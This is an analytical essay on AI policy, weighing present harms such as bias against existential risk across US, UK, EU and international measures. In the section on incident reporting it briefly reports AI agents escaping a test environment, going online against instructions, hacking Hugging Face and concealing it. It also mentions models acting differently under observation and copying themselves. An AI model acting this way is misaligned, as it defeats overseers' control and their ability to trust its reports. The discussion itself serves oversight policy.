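President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first big American AI policy after that spring's warnings about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. This is some evidence that the warnings did not crowd out work on present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had argued that month that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislative attention from existing ones. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference that year, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

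President Trump revoked the order, which addressed both kinds of harm, in January 2025. For people worried about bias, the change of government probably mattered far more than any competition with work on existential risk.

Britain provides better evidence for the distraction hypothesis. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought existing national and international processes could handle better. In February 2025, the government told its AI Security Institute not to focus on bias and left work on bias to other programmes.

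Dividing the work like this is reasonable if the other programmes have enough staff and money, but otherwise it amounts to neglect. We could find out by comparing what the department spent on bias before and after the change. A fall in spending would not necessarily be due to longtermism, since the institute's new focus also covers ordinary crime and national security.

Loi and colleagues also worry about who advises politicians. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology expert in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence that effective altruists had access, but not that present harms got less attention as a result. The forums those senators held also covered jobs, elections and privacy.

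Some politicians work on both present harms and long-term risks. Phillips reports that in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. Sanders has also campaigned for decades on workers' pay and corporate power. But if the bill takes up much of his staff's time, they will have less for other work.

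### Can present harms lead to existential ones?

Work on one horizon can also help with the other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that people worried about the long term should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could strongly affect later outcomes. Decisions made now may limit later choices, which they call path dependence. People who work on present harms could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study long-term risks. Brauner and Chan likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that tackling present problems could help prevent extinction.

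Suppose a government gives inspectors the right to examine hiring software. When more capable systems arrive, the government will already have trained inspectors and court rulings about what companies must hand over. But if the law defines AI as software that scores people, the inspectors may have no power over an AI agent that runs a company's computers. Much valuable work on present harms, such as cancelling a family's wrongful debt, will have little effect on the distant future.

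Kasirzadeh suggests a more dramatic link. Under the accumulative hypothesis, lesser harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040:

1. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to tell what is true, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into household devices and use them for larger attacks.
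3. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and financial markets crash.
4. People riot, and false stories that were already circulating make it harder to restore order.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But this interconnected world also recovered from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh explains well how a crisis could become global, but says much less about why nobody could ever rebuild afterwards.

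Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on such monitoring. Suppose the chance of a permanent collapse is 1 in 10,000 per decade when institutions are healthy and 10 in 10,000 when AI has badly weakened them. A programme that prevents a tenth of that increase lowers the chance of collapse by 9 in 100,000, nine times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill hope for from $1 billion of AI safety work. But if weak institutions raise the chance only to 1.1 in 10,000, the same programme lowers it by one in a million, a tenth of what they hope for. No one has measured how much weak institutions raise the risk.

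Loi and colleagues propose a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, and governments then fail to coordinate and so can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They may be right about the neglect, but each link in their chain is uncertain too, and "about as plausible" is the kind of subjective estimate they criticise in longtermists.

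The two kinds of existential risk would need different oversight. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans, to guard against a sudden takeover. For gradual decline, a network of regulators would share what each finds in its own sector, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A government could do both, but monitoring every sector takes a lot of people.

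### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published an article calling people who care about current systems and those who care about future ones "natural allies". The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, has said they are not. She sees people who warn about existential risk as powerful latecomers who overlook years of work by critics of AI.

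The two camps may be smaller than their dispute suggests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in the two fields. Only 22% of the authors in its data had contributed to more than one paper. Many of the others may have no lasting loyalty to either side, although some probably publish elsewhere.

Baum would divide researchers by motive instead of time horizon, separating those who build AI for its intellectual interest from those who want it to benefit society. Members of the second group could promote three things together even if they disagree about time horizons: a professional norm of caring about AI's effects, technical research that makes any AI system safer, and policies that last. Baum suggests starting with present harms because AI researchers more readily accept that they matter. Norms against slavery and racism have lasted,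 so a norm of caring about AI's effects might still guide researchers when much more powerful systems arrive. However, researchers can easily agree to "benefit society" because the phrase doesn't specify who should benefit first.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure and set aside their disagreement about the reasons for it. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas think such agreements make sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

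People focused on present harms and people focused on long-term risks may be able to work together in four areas of AI policy: norms about publishing research that people could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on surveillance and manipulation. For example, someone who wants to protect today's citizens and someone who wants to stop a future regime from making its values permanent could both vote for the same law limiting surveillance.

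Stix and Maas use historical examples to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, and researchers arguably missed a chance to get politicians involved. These examples are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate their point. The missile treaty also depended on the American and Soviet governments wanting it.

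Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. An agreement may fall apart when AI changes and the hidden disagreement starts to matter. The two sides may also settle for one policy when further discussion would have led them to a better one. Or they may agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which stops the debate without changing what anyone does. So Stix and Maas want each agreement to name a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with listed safety tests.

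Combining both causes in one bill can also lose votes. Suppose 30% of legislators want a law on bias, another 30% want one on catastrophic risk, and the rest want neither. A combined bill could pass with 60%. But if a fifth of each group can't accept the other half of the bill, support falls to 48% and the bill fails.

Some ethicists think the two sides would make more progress if they assessed risks separately from their politics. They could estimate how likely a runaway AI is, and how much damage it would do, without considering whether companies benefit when people talk about it. Under ordinary risk management, people would estimate the probability and impact of every risk, from biased benefit decisions to extinction, and then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A government might decide that a risk is real but too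 small to act on yet.

This would help people who broadly trust such estimates. It won't satisfy critics who see the choice of which risks to measure as itself political, or who, like the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, link longtermism to eugenics. But the dispute over whether work on extinction risk distracts from present harms depends heavily on the size of the risks. Hardly anyone would call that work a distraction if the danger of extinction were 10% within a few decades, but if the danger is negligible, any money spent on it is wasted, whether or not bias researchers would have received it.

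### Two measures that serve both horizons

Incident reporting is one measure that serves both horizons. A law could require companies and public bodies to tell a regulator when an AI system causes serious harm or gets around its restrictions. The regulator would investigate, look for patterns and warn other users of the same system.

If several councils reported that the same software had wrongly stopped people's benefits, the regulator could find the fault before more councils bought the software. Reports could also reveal dangerous behaviour in advanced systems. Phillips describes OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment, went online against explicit instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Other developers need to know how that happened, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

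The two sides may still disagree about what companies should report. Suppose a regulator can investigate 500 reports a year. If companies have to report every complaint, the regulator might receive 10,000, including 20 about AI systems escaping control. Investigating 500 at random would catch, on average, one of those 20. If companies report only major failures, the regulator might receive 400 and investigate them all, but it would miss most wrongful refusals of benefits. A sensible compromise is to count every report, so that patterns of small harms show up in the statistics, and to investigate the gravest ones individually.

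Outside audits would also help with both present harms and long-term risks. Independent experts would get access to a system, its training data and records of its use, and would publish their main findings. Obermeyer and colleagues relied on similar access in their health-care study. Auditors looking for dangerous capabilities need access too, because a company racing to release a model has reasons not to search for them thoroughly.

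Audits for bias and audits for loss of control can share a legal right of access, rules to keep auditors independent and protection for trade secrets, but their tests have less in common. An auditor checking for bias compares decisions about different groups of people, while one checking for loss of control might test whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be under observation. A system can easily pass one audit and fail the other, so a general "audited" label would mislead the public.

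### Where the two horizons conflict

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, study and change the model. Many people who focus on present harms favour this. Researchers can look for bias without asking the company's permission, and small firms and poorer countries depend less on a few large technology companies. But anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Stix and Maas note that some people therefore worry about the open development of advanced AI. Reddel, in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, treats openness as a central point of conflict between the two camps.

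Open models can also worsen present harms and help reduce long-term risks. People use them to make deepfake pornography, and independent researchers use them to study how to keep AI under control. The conflict between the two horizons over publishing a model's weights is small when the model is no more capable than those already available. It is greatest for the most capable models, where a mistake could do serious harm and publication can't be undone. A company that keeps the weights private can still publish them later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear.

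Governments could require companies to let approved auditors examine a model's private weights on secure computers. That would give researchers much of the access they need to find bias. But it would not help a small firm or a poorer country that wants to run the model itself. The company would also keep its power over everyone who relies on the model, which is a serious loss for someone mainly concerned about the concentration of power.

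Regulators also have too few experts. Suppose an agency has 20 AI specialists, a bias audit takes one specialist two months, and a thorough test of an advanced model takes one specialist a year. The agency could do 120 bias audits a year or 20 model tests. Each extra model test would mean six fewer bias audits, even if one law required both.

Hiring more people would ease the conflict, but Baum points out that AI experts can earn far more in the private sector. Baum hopes a stronger norm of benefiting society would persuade some of them to accept lower pay. A government could also charge developers for tests and use the money to raise salaries. Until the new staff arrive, the agency could give each kind of work a minimum share of its specialists' time, so that it doesn't move them all off benefits audits for a year when an alarming new model appears.

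## How do governments decide which AI risks come first?

Governments mostly rank risks by how likely each one is within a few years and how much damage it would do. This method suits floods and power cuts, which strike suddenly and often enough for officials to estimate the odds, but it suits AI less well. Algorithmic bias can harm people for years without causing an emergency, and a loss of control over advanced AI might come just after the period that officials consider. A government can therefore leave either risk off its main list without deciding it is unimportant.

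### List, score, rank, assign

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Officials list what could go wrong.
2. They estimate how likely each event is within a fixed number of years, and how bad it would be.
3. They rank the events on those two scores.
4. They make a department or agency responsible for each one.

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risks of any kind. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Users of the standard choose their own timescale. Dividing effort this way can waste money. If one risk has ten times the expected harm of another but nobody knows how to reduce it, the rule would still give it ten-elevenths of the budget.

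The AI Risk Management Framework, from the American standards agency NIST, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its four functions cover who is responsible ("Govern"), what could go wrong where people will use the system ("Map"), testing ("Measure"), and which risks to treat first ("Manage"). NIST doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but it advises organisations to stop developing or using a system if severe harm is already happening or the risk is catastrophic, at least until they can manage the risk. This advice could apply to a hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants and to a model that might escape control, but NIST doesn't rank one above the other.

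The UK government applies the procedure to the whole country and publishes a version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks as the *National Risk Register 2026*. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, each risk belongs to a department or another public body, which must assess it.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score risks. They take the worst plausible version of each event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe effects across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security. They also score its likelihood from 1 to 5, where 1 means below 0.2%, 3 means 1% to 5%, and 5 means above 25%.

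A pandemic caused by an unknown "disease X" gets 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which puts it among the most significant of the register's 95 risks. A national power cut also gets 5 for impact. Because 5 is the highest score, human extinction would get the same. It might not get a score if officials treated it as one of the extremes they exclude.

### How the window changes the ranking

The register covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious threats, because these change faster. The table shows how much the length of this period matters for two invented risks. One has a 1.5% chance of happening every year. The other can't happen for six years and then has a 4% chance each year.

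| Window | Chance of the steady risk | Chance of the late risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 7.3% | 0% |
| 10 years | 14.0% | 15.1% |
| 20 years | 26.1% | 43.5% |

The late risk is missing from a five-year list, ranks about level with the steady risk over ten years, and ranks far above it over 20. The ranking changes even though nobody has learned anything new about either risk. Even the steady risk's likelihood score drops from 4 to 3 if officials class it as malicious and look only two years ahead. They would have trouble classifying an AI system that deceives its operators, because that is partly an accident and partly an attack.

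A short window makes sense for emergency planners, who use the register to decide what to stockpile and practise. An estimate for 15 years from now would be little help to them. More distant risks can also be added to a later edition once they are less than five years away, but that is too late for a risk that takes ten years to prepare for. A sensible window would therefore be at least as long as the slowest useful precaution takes to put in place.

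The register also leaves out slow harms, because it covers discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely within two to five years. The minister Dan Jarvis described its scope this way in October 2025, when an MP asked how it had dealt with climate tipping points (the Cabinet Office's *Climate Change* (2025)). Software that wrongly rejects a few hundred job applicants a week will never need an emergency response, even if it harms more people over 20 years than a flood does.

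### The gap between Britain's two lists

In July 2025 the UK government published a second list of risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers slow problems. Officials concluded that the usual probability-based scoring works less well for risks that persist for years and affect whole systems, so they used research, workshops and scenarios to describe 26 of them. They suggested that organisations imagine how these risks might develop over 20 years or more.

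The chapter on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, cyber-attacks, lost jobs and a possible arms race. It doesn't score these problems, so a minister who can tackle only one can't use the chapter to choose which. Its first example of a mitigation is the AI Security Institute, but five months earlier the government had told the institute not to focus on bias.

The chapter also doesn't describe people losing control of an AI system. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. Jarvis made no promise in his reply, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He pointed to the chronic risks and to a separate AI risk register at the science department, DSIT, which does include loss of control. When the new national register came out in July, its guide still classed AI as a chronic risk and mentioned no loss-of-control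 scenario among the new entries.

Officials therefore haven't ignored the danger, and a department is responsible for managing it. But people who plan from the national register can't compare it with a pandemic or a power cut. Separate lists are reasonable for experts who need detail on AI, but they make it harder to decide how much of a shared budget should go to AI risks.

### Ranking by urgency and consequences

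The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes a different method. It comes from a programme that includes Chinese universities and technology companies, along with researchers and standards bodies from other countries. One of the programme's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argued in 2019 for closer links between work on near-term and long-term problems.

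The method replaces likelihood with urgency. A risk is more urgent if it already causes frequent harm, if similar harms can spread quickly, or if little time remains to intervene. Its potential consequences depend on how many people it could reach, how long the harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Combining the two gives four responses:

| Urgency | Potential consequences | Response |
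|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Contain the harm quickly and help the victims |
| Lower | Wide, building up gradually | Monitor for years and adjust early |
| High | Wide and hard to reverse | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

The second row would include problems that the British emergency register leaves out. The World Internet Conference describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. The tutor improved their practice scores, but after the researchers took it away, those students scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI tools. A lower exam mark is not an emergency, but it could matter a great deal if most of a generation learned this way.

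The method relies on what its authors call qualitative comparisons, without numerical scores or thresholds. It treats a risk as urgent if it is already causing harm or if the chance to prevent it is about to end, but the report doesn't explain how to weigh these two reasons against each other.

Leaving out likelihood is a bigger weakness. It lets officials act on a danger whose probability nobody knows, which is useful for advanced AI, but they could also put a far-fetched disaster in the same category as a probable one. They would still need a rough probability before deciding how much to spend.

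### Three AI risks under both methods

The table applies both methods to a biased hiring tool, a drone that chooses its own targets, and an advanced AI system that escapes human control. The placements are illustrative. The World Internet Conference excludes military AI, so placing the drone on its grid goes beyond the method's intended use.

| Risk | British likelihood and impact scores | Urgency and consequences |
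|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Very likely, but low national impact and no emergency, so probably left out | High urgency, fairly local: contain quickly |
| Autonomous weapon | Counted within existing entries on terrorism or attacks by states | Urgency disputed, consequences potentially wide |
| Loss of control | Impact 5, likelihood anywhere from 1 to 4 | High urgency, wide and hard to reverse: test before release |

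The hiring tool ranks higher under the newer method because its harm is already happening and can spread with each new customer. How high it ranks depends on how many employers use it. A fault at one employer is local and fairly easy to correct. If most large employers buy the same software, an applicant may be wrongly rejected by all of them, and a lost career can't be restored. The case for testing before release is then much stronger.

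A register of national emergencies is a poor guide to the risks of autonomous weapons. Officials would score an attack on a British airport whether a person or a computer had picked the target, so autonomy would affect the score only if it made the attack more likely or more damaging. Deaths in Ukraine would barely affect the score, and officials would not record that weapons rules may become harder to agree on after 2028.

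Ranking risks by urgency at least takes that deadline into account, but the result depends on which aspect of urgency officials stress. Those who look mainly at present harm will find about five reported deaths and recommend monitoring, while those who look at how fast the hardware is spreading and how little time diplomats have left will want limits before armies deploy the weapons widely.

The British score for loss of control depends almost entirely on whose estimates officials believe. The forecasting tournaments' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.01% to 0.35%, would give a likelihood of 1 or 2. The Delphi experts' estimate of 17% for AI pursuing its own goals would give a 4, in the same box as disease X. These estimates use different definitions of catastrophe, so officials would have to settle on one scenario before they could score it.

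The newer method avoids this dispute and recommends safeguards before deployment in either case. The World Internet Conference wants developers to be cautious with work that could lead to superintelligence until they have shown that it is safe and controllable. That is a strong demand, given that the report describes the likelihood of the danger as uncertain.

Urgency is also hard to judge without records of what has gone wrong. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the others, officials would probably learn about urgent harms from the news, which tends to cover a dramatic failure sooner than less visible harms, such as AI systems wrongly turning down large numbers of applicants.

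### Why the EU's bias rules come later

Lawmakers also set priorities by choosing when duties begin. The EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. Makers of this software will have to check their training data for bias, keep records and design the software so that people can oversee it.

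The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, including autonomous weapons.

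The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026. The table combines the original dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those rules | August 2026 | Unchanged |
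| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers of the most capable models will therefore have had duties for 28 months when the makers of hiring software get theirs. The law that postponed the hiring-software duties, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it took effect on 27 July, only six days before those duties would have begun.

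The main reason seems practical. Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and relied on a code of practice instead. Starting with a few large developers is also easier than starting with every company that sells hiring or credit software.

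The delay therefore doesn't show that European lawmakers consider catastrophe more important than discrimination. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to hiring tools, and the EU has banned some practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025. The amending law added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect this month. But an applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than the original Act would have provided.

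Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic because they only give Brussels more time. People who campaign against bias can object to the same delay because it leaves applicants waiting for protection. Both can fairly complain that lawmakers postponed the debate over what the Act should require.

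### American orders and a British proposal

Unlike the EU, the United States has no general federal law that sorts AI uses by risk. In 2026 it acted mainly through existing powers and presidential orders, such as the June memorandum on autonomous weapons.

A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke the order just as fast, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI. Executive orders are therefore better suited to immediate problems than to dangers that may take several presidencies to manage.

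Britain wants to start with an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Burnham hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

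- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main concern is loss of control. The AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Incident reports and independent checks could also expose biased software, but only if the compact covers it. The compact's four parts don't mention discrimination, and serving the public good could be read to include it or not.

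The British government will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Most of the leading developers are abroad, so a British law would have limited reach. But waiting for an agreement lets other governments delay Britain's law, and the November talks on autonomous weapons showed how easily large powers can weaken a text that needs everyone's consent. Britain could require incident reports at home while it negotiates.

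The government is already doing something similar for cyber-attacks. After an attack on the work and pensions department that Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, it promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Legislation is much easier to justify after a recent attack on a ministry than on the basis of a future loss of control over AI.

### Why elected governments look a few years ahead

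Politicians have to fund prevention now but may leave office before it does any good. Even if it works, voters see only that nothing happened. Future people can't vote, while people who would lose money from a new rule can complain at once.

There is good evidence that voters reward visible help more than prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage. Presidents therefore had little electoral incentive to fund preparedness.

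Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, used survey experiments to study why people prefer policies that bring benefits sooner. They found that doubt about whether later benefits would arrive mattered a great deal, so impatience may not be the main cause. If that is right, a government can win support for long-term measures by making its promises more believable, for instance by giving the money to a body that ministers can't easily take it back from.

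Short-termism doesn't always favour action on present harms from AI over future ones, because the incentive is strongest for action that people can see, such as a summit or help for the victims of a scandal. A minister who pays for audits of hiring software gets little credit, because applicants never learn about the rejections that the audits prevented. Burnham's warning also shows that a leader may see some political benefit in talking about a danger that has not arrived.

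### Giving the future an official voice

One of the best-known remedies is a 2015 Welsh law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and try to prevent problems or keep them from getting worse. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies, can review how they work, and reports before each Welsh election. The commissioner can't block a decision. Public bodies must normally follow the commissioner's recommendations, but they can refuse with a good reason or choose another course.

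It is hard to tell how much difference the law has made. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned plans for a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner at the time, Sophie Howe, had opposed it, but the first minister gave its cost and environmental harm as reasons and might have cancelled it anyway. The courts have been reluctant to enforce the law. When opponents of a school closure relied on it, a High Court judge found its duties too general and aspirational to help them.

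Stronger powers can make an office for future generations less likely to survive. In 2001, Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine bills, but parliament didn't renew the post after its first five-year term. Hungary set up a similar office in 2008 and merged it into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. These cases suggest that such an office needs legal protection as well as powers, though they are too few to prove that politicians will always remove a commissioner who gets in their way.

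Another remedy is to break a distant goal into nearer deadlines. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions about 12 years ahead, and an independent committee reports on their progress every year. Ministers can still miss the limits, but the reports make a failure hard to hide. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because no single measure of its danger is as clear as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A government could still set dates for practical steps, such as having enough inspectors to test every leading model before release.

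Scheduled reviews are cheaper and easier to adopt. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The British government plans a new analysis of chronic risks before the end of this Parliament. That might be often enough to reassess a risk such as an ageing population, but several generations of AI models could appear in the meantime.

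The World Internet Conference would also reassess a system when many more people begin to use it, when it enters a high-impact setting, or when similar incidents cluster. Officials might review a hiring tool once it screens a million applicants a year, or an advanced model as soon as tests show that it can copy itself to another computer. They would have to choose such triggers in advance and give someone the power to act on them, because a company about to release a profitable model will have a strong incentive to argue that the trigger has not been met.
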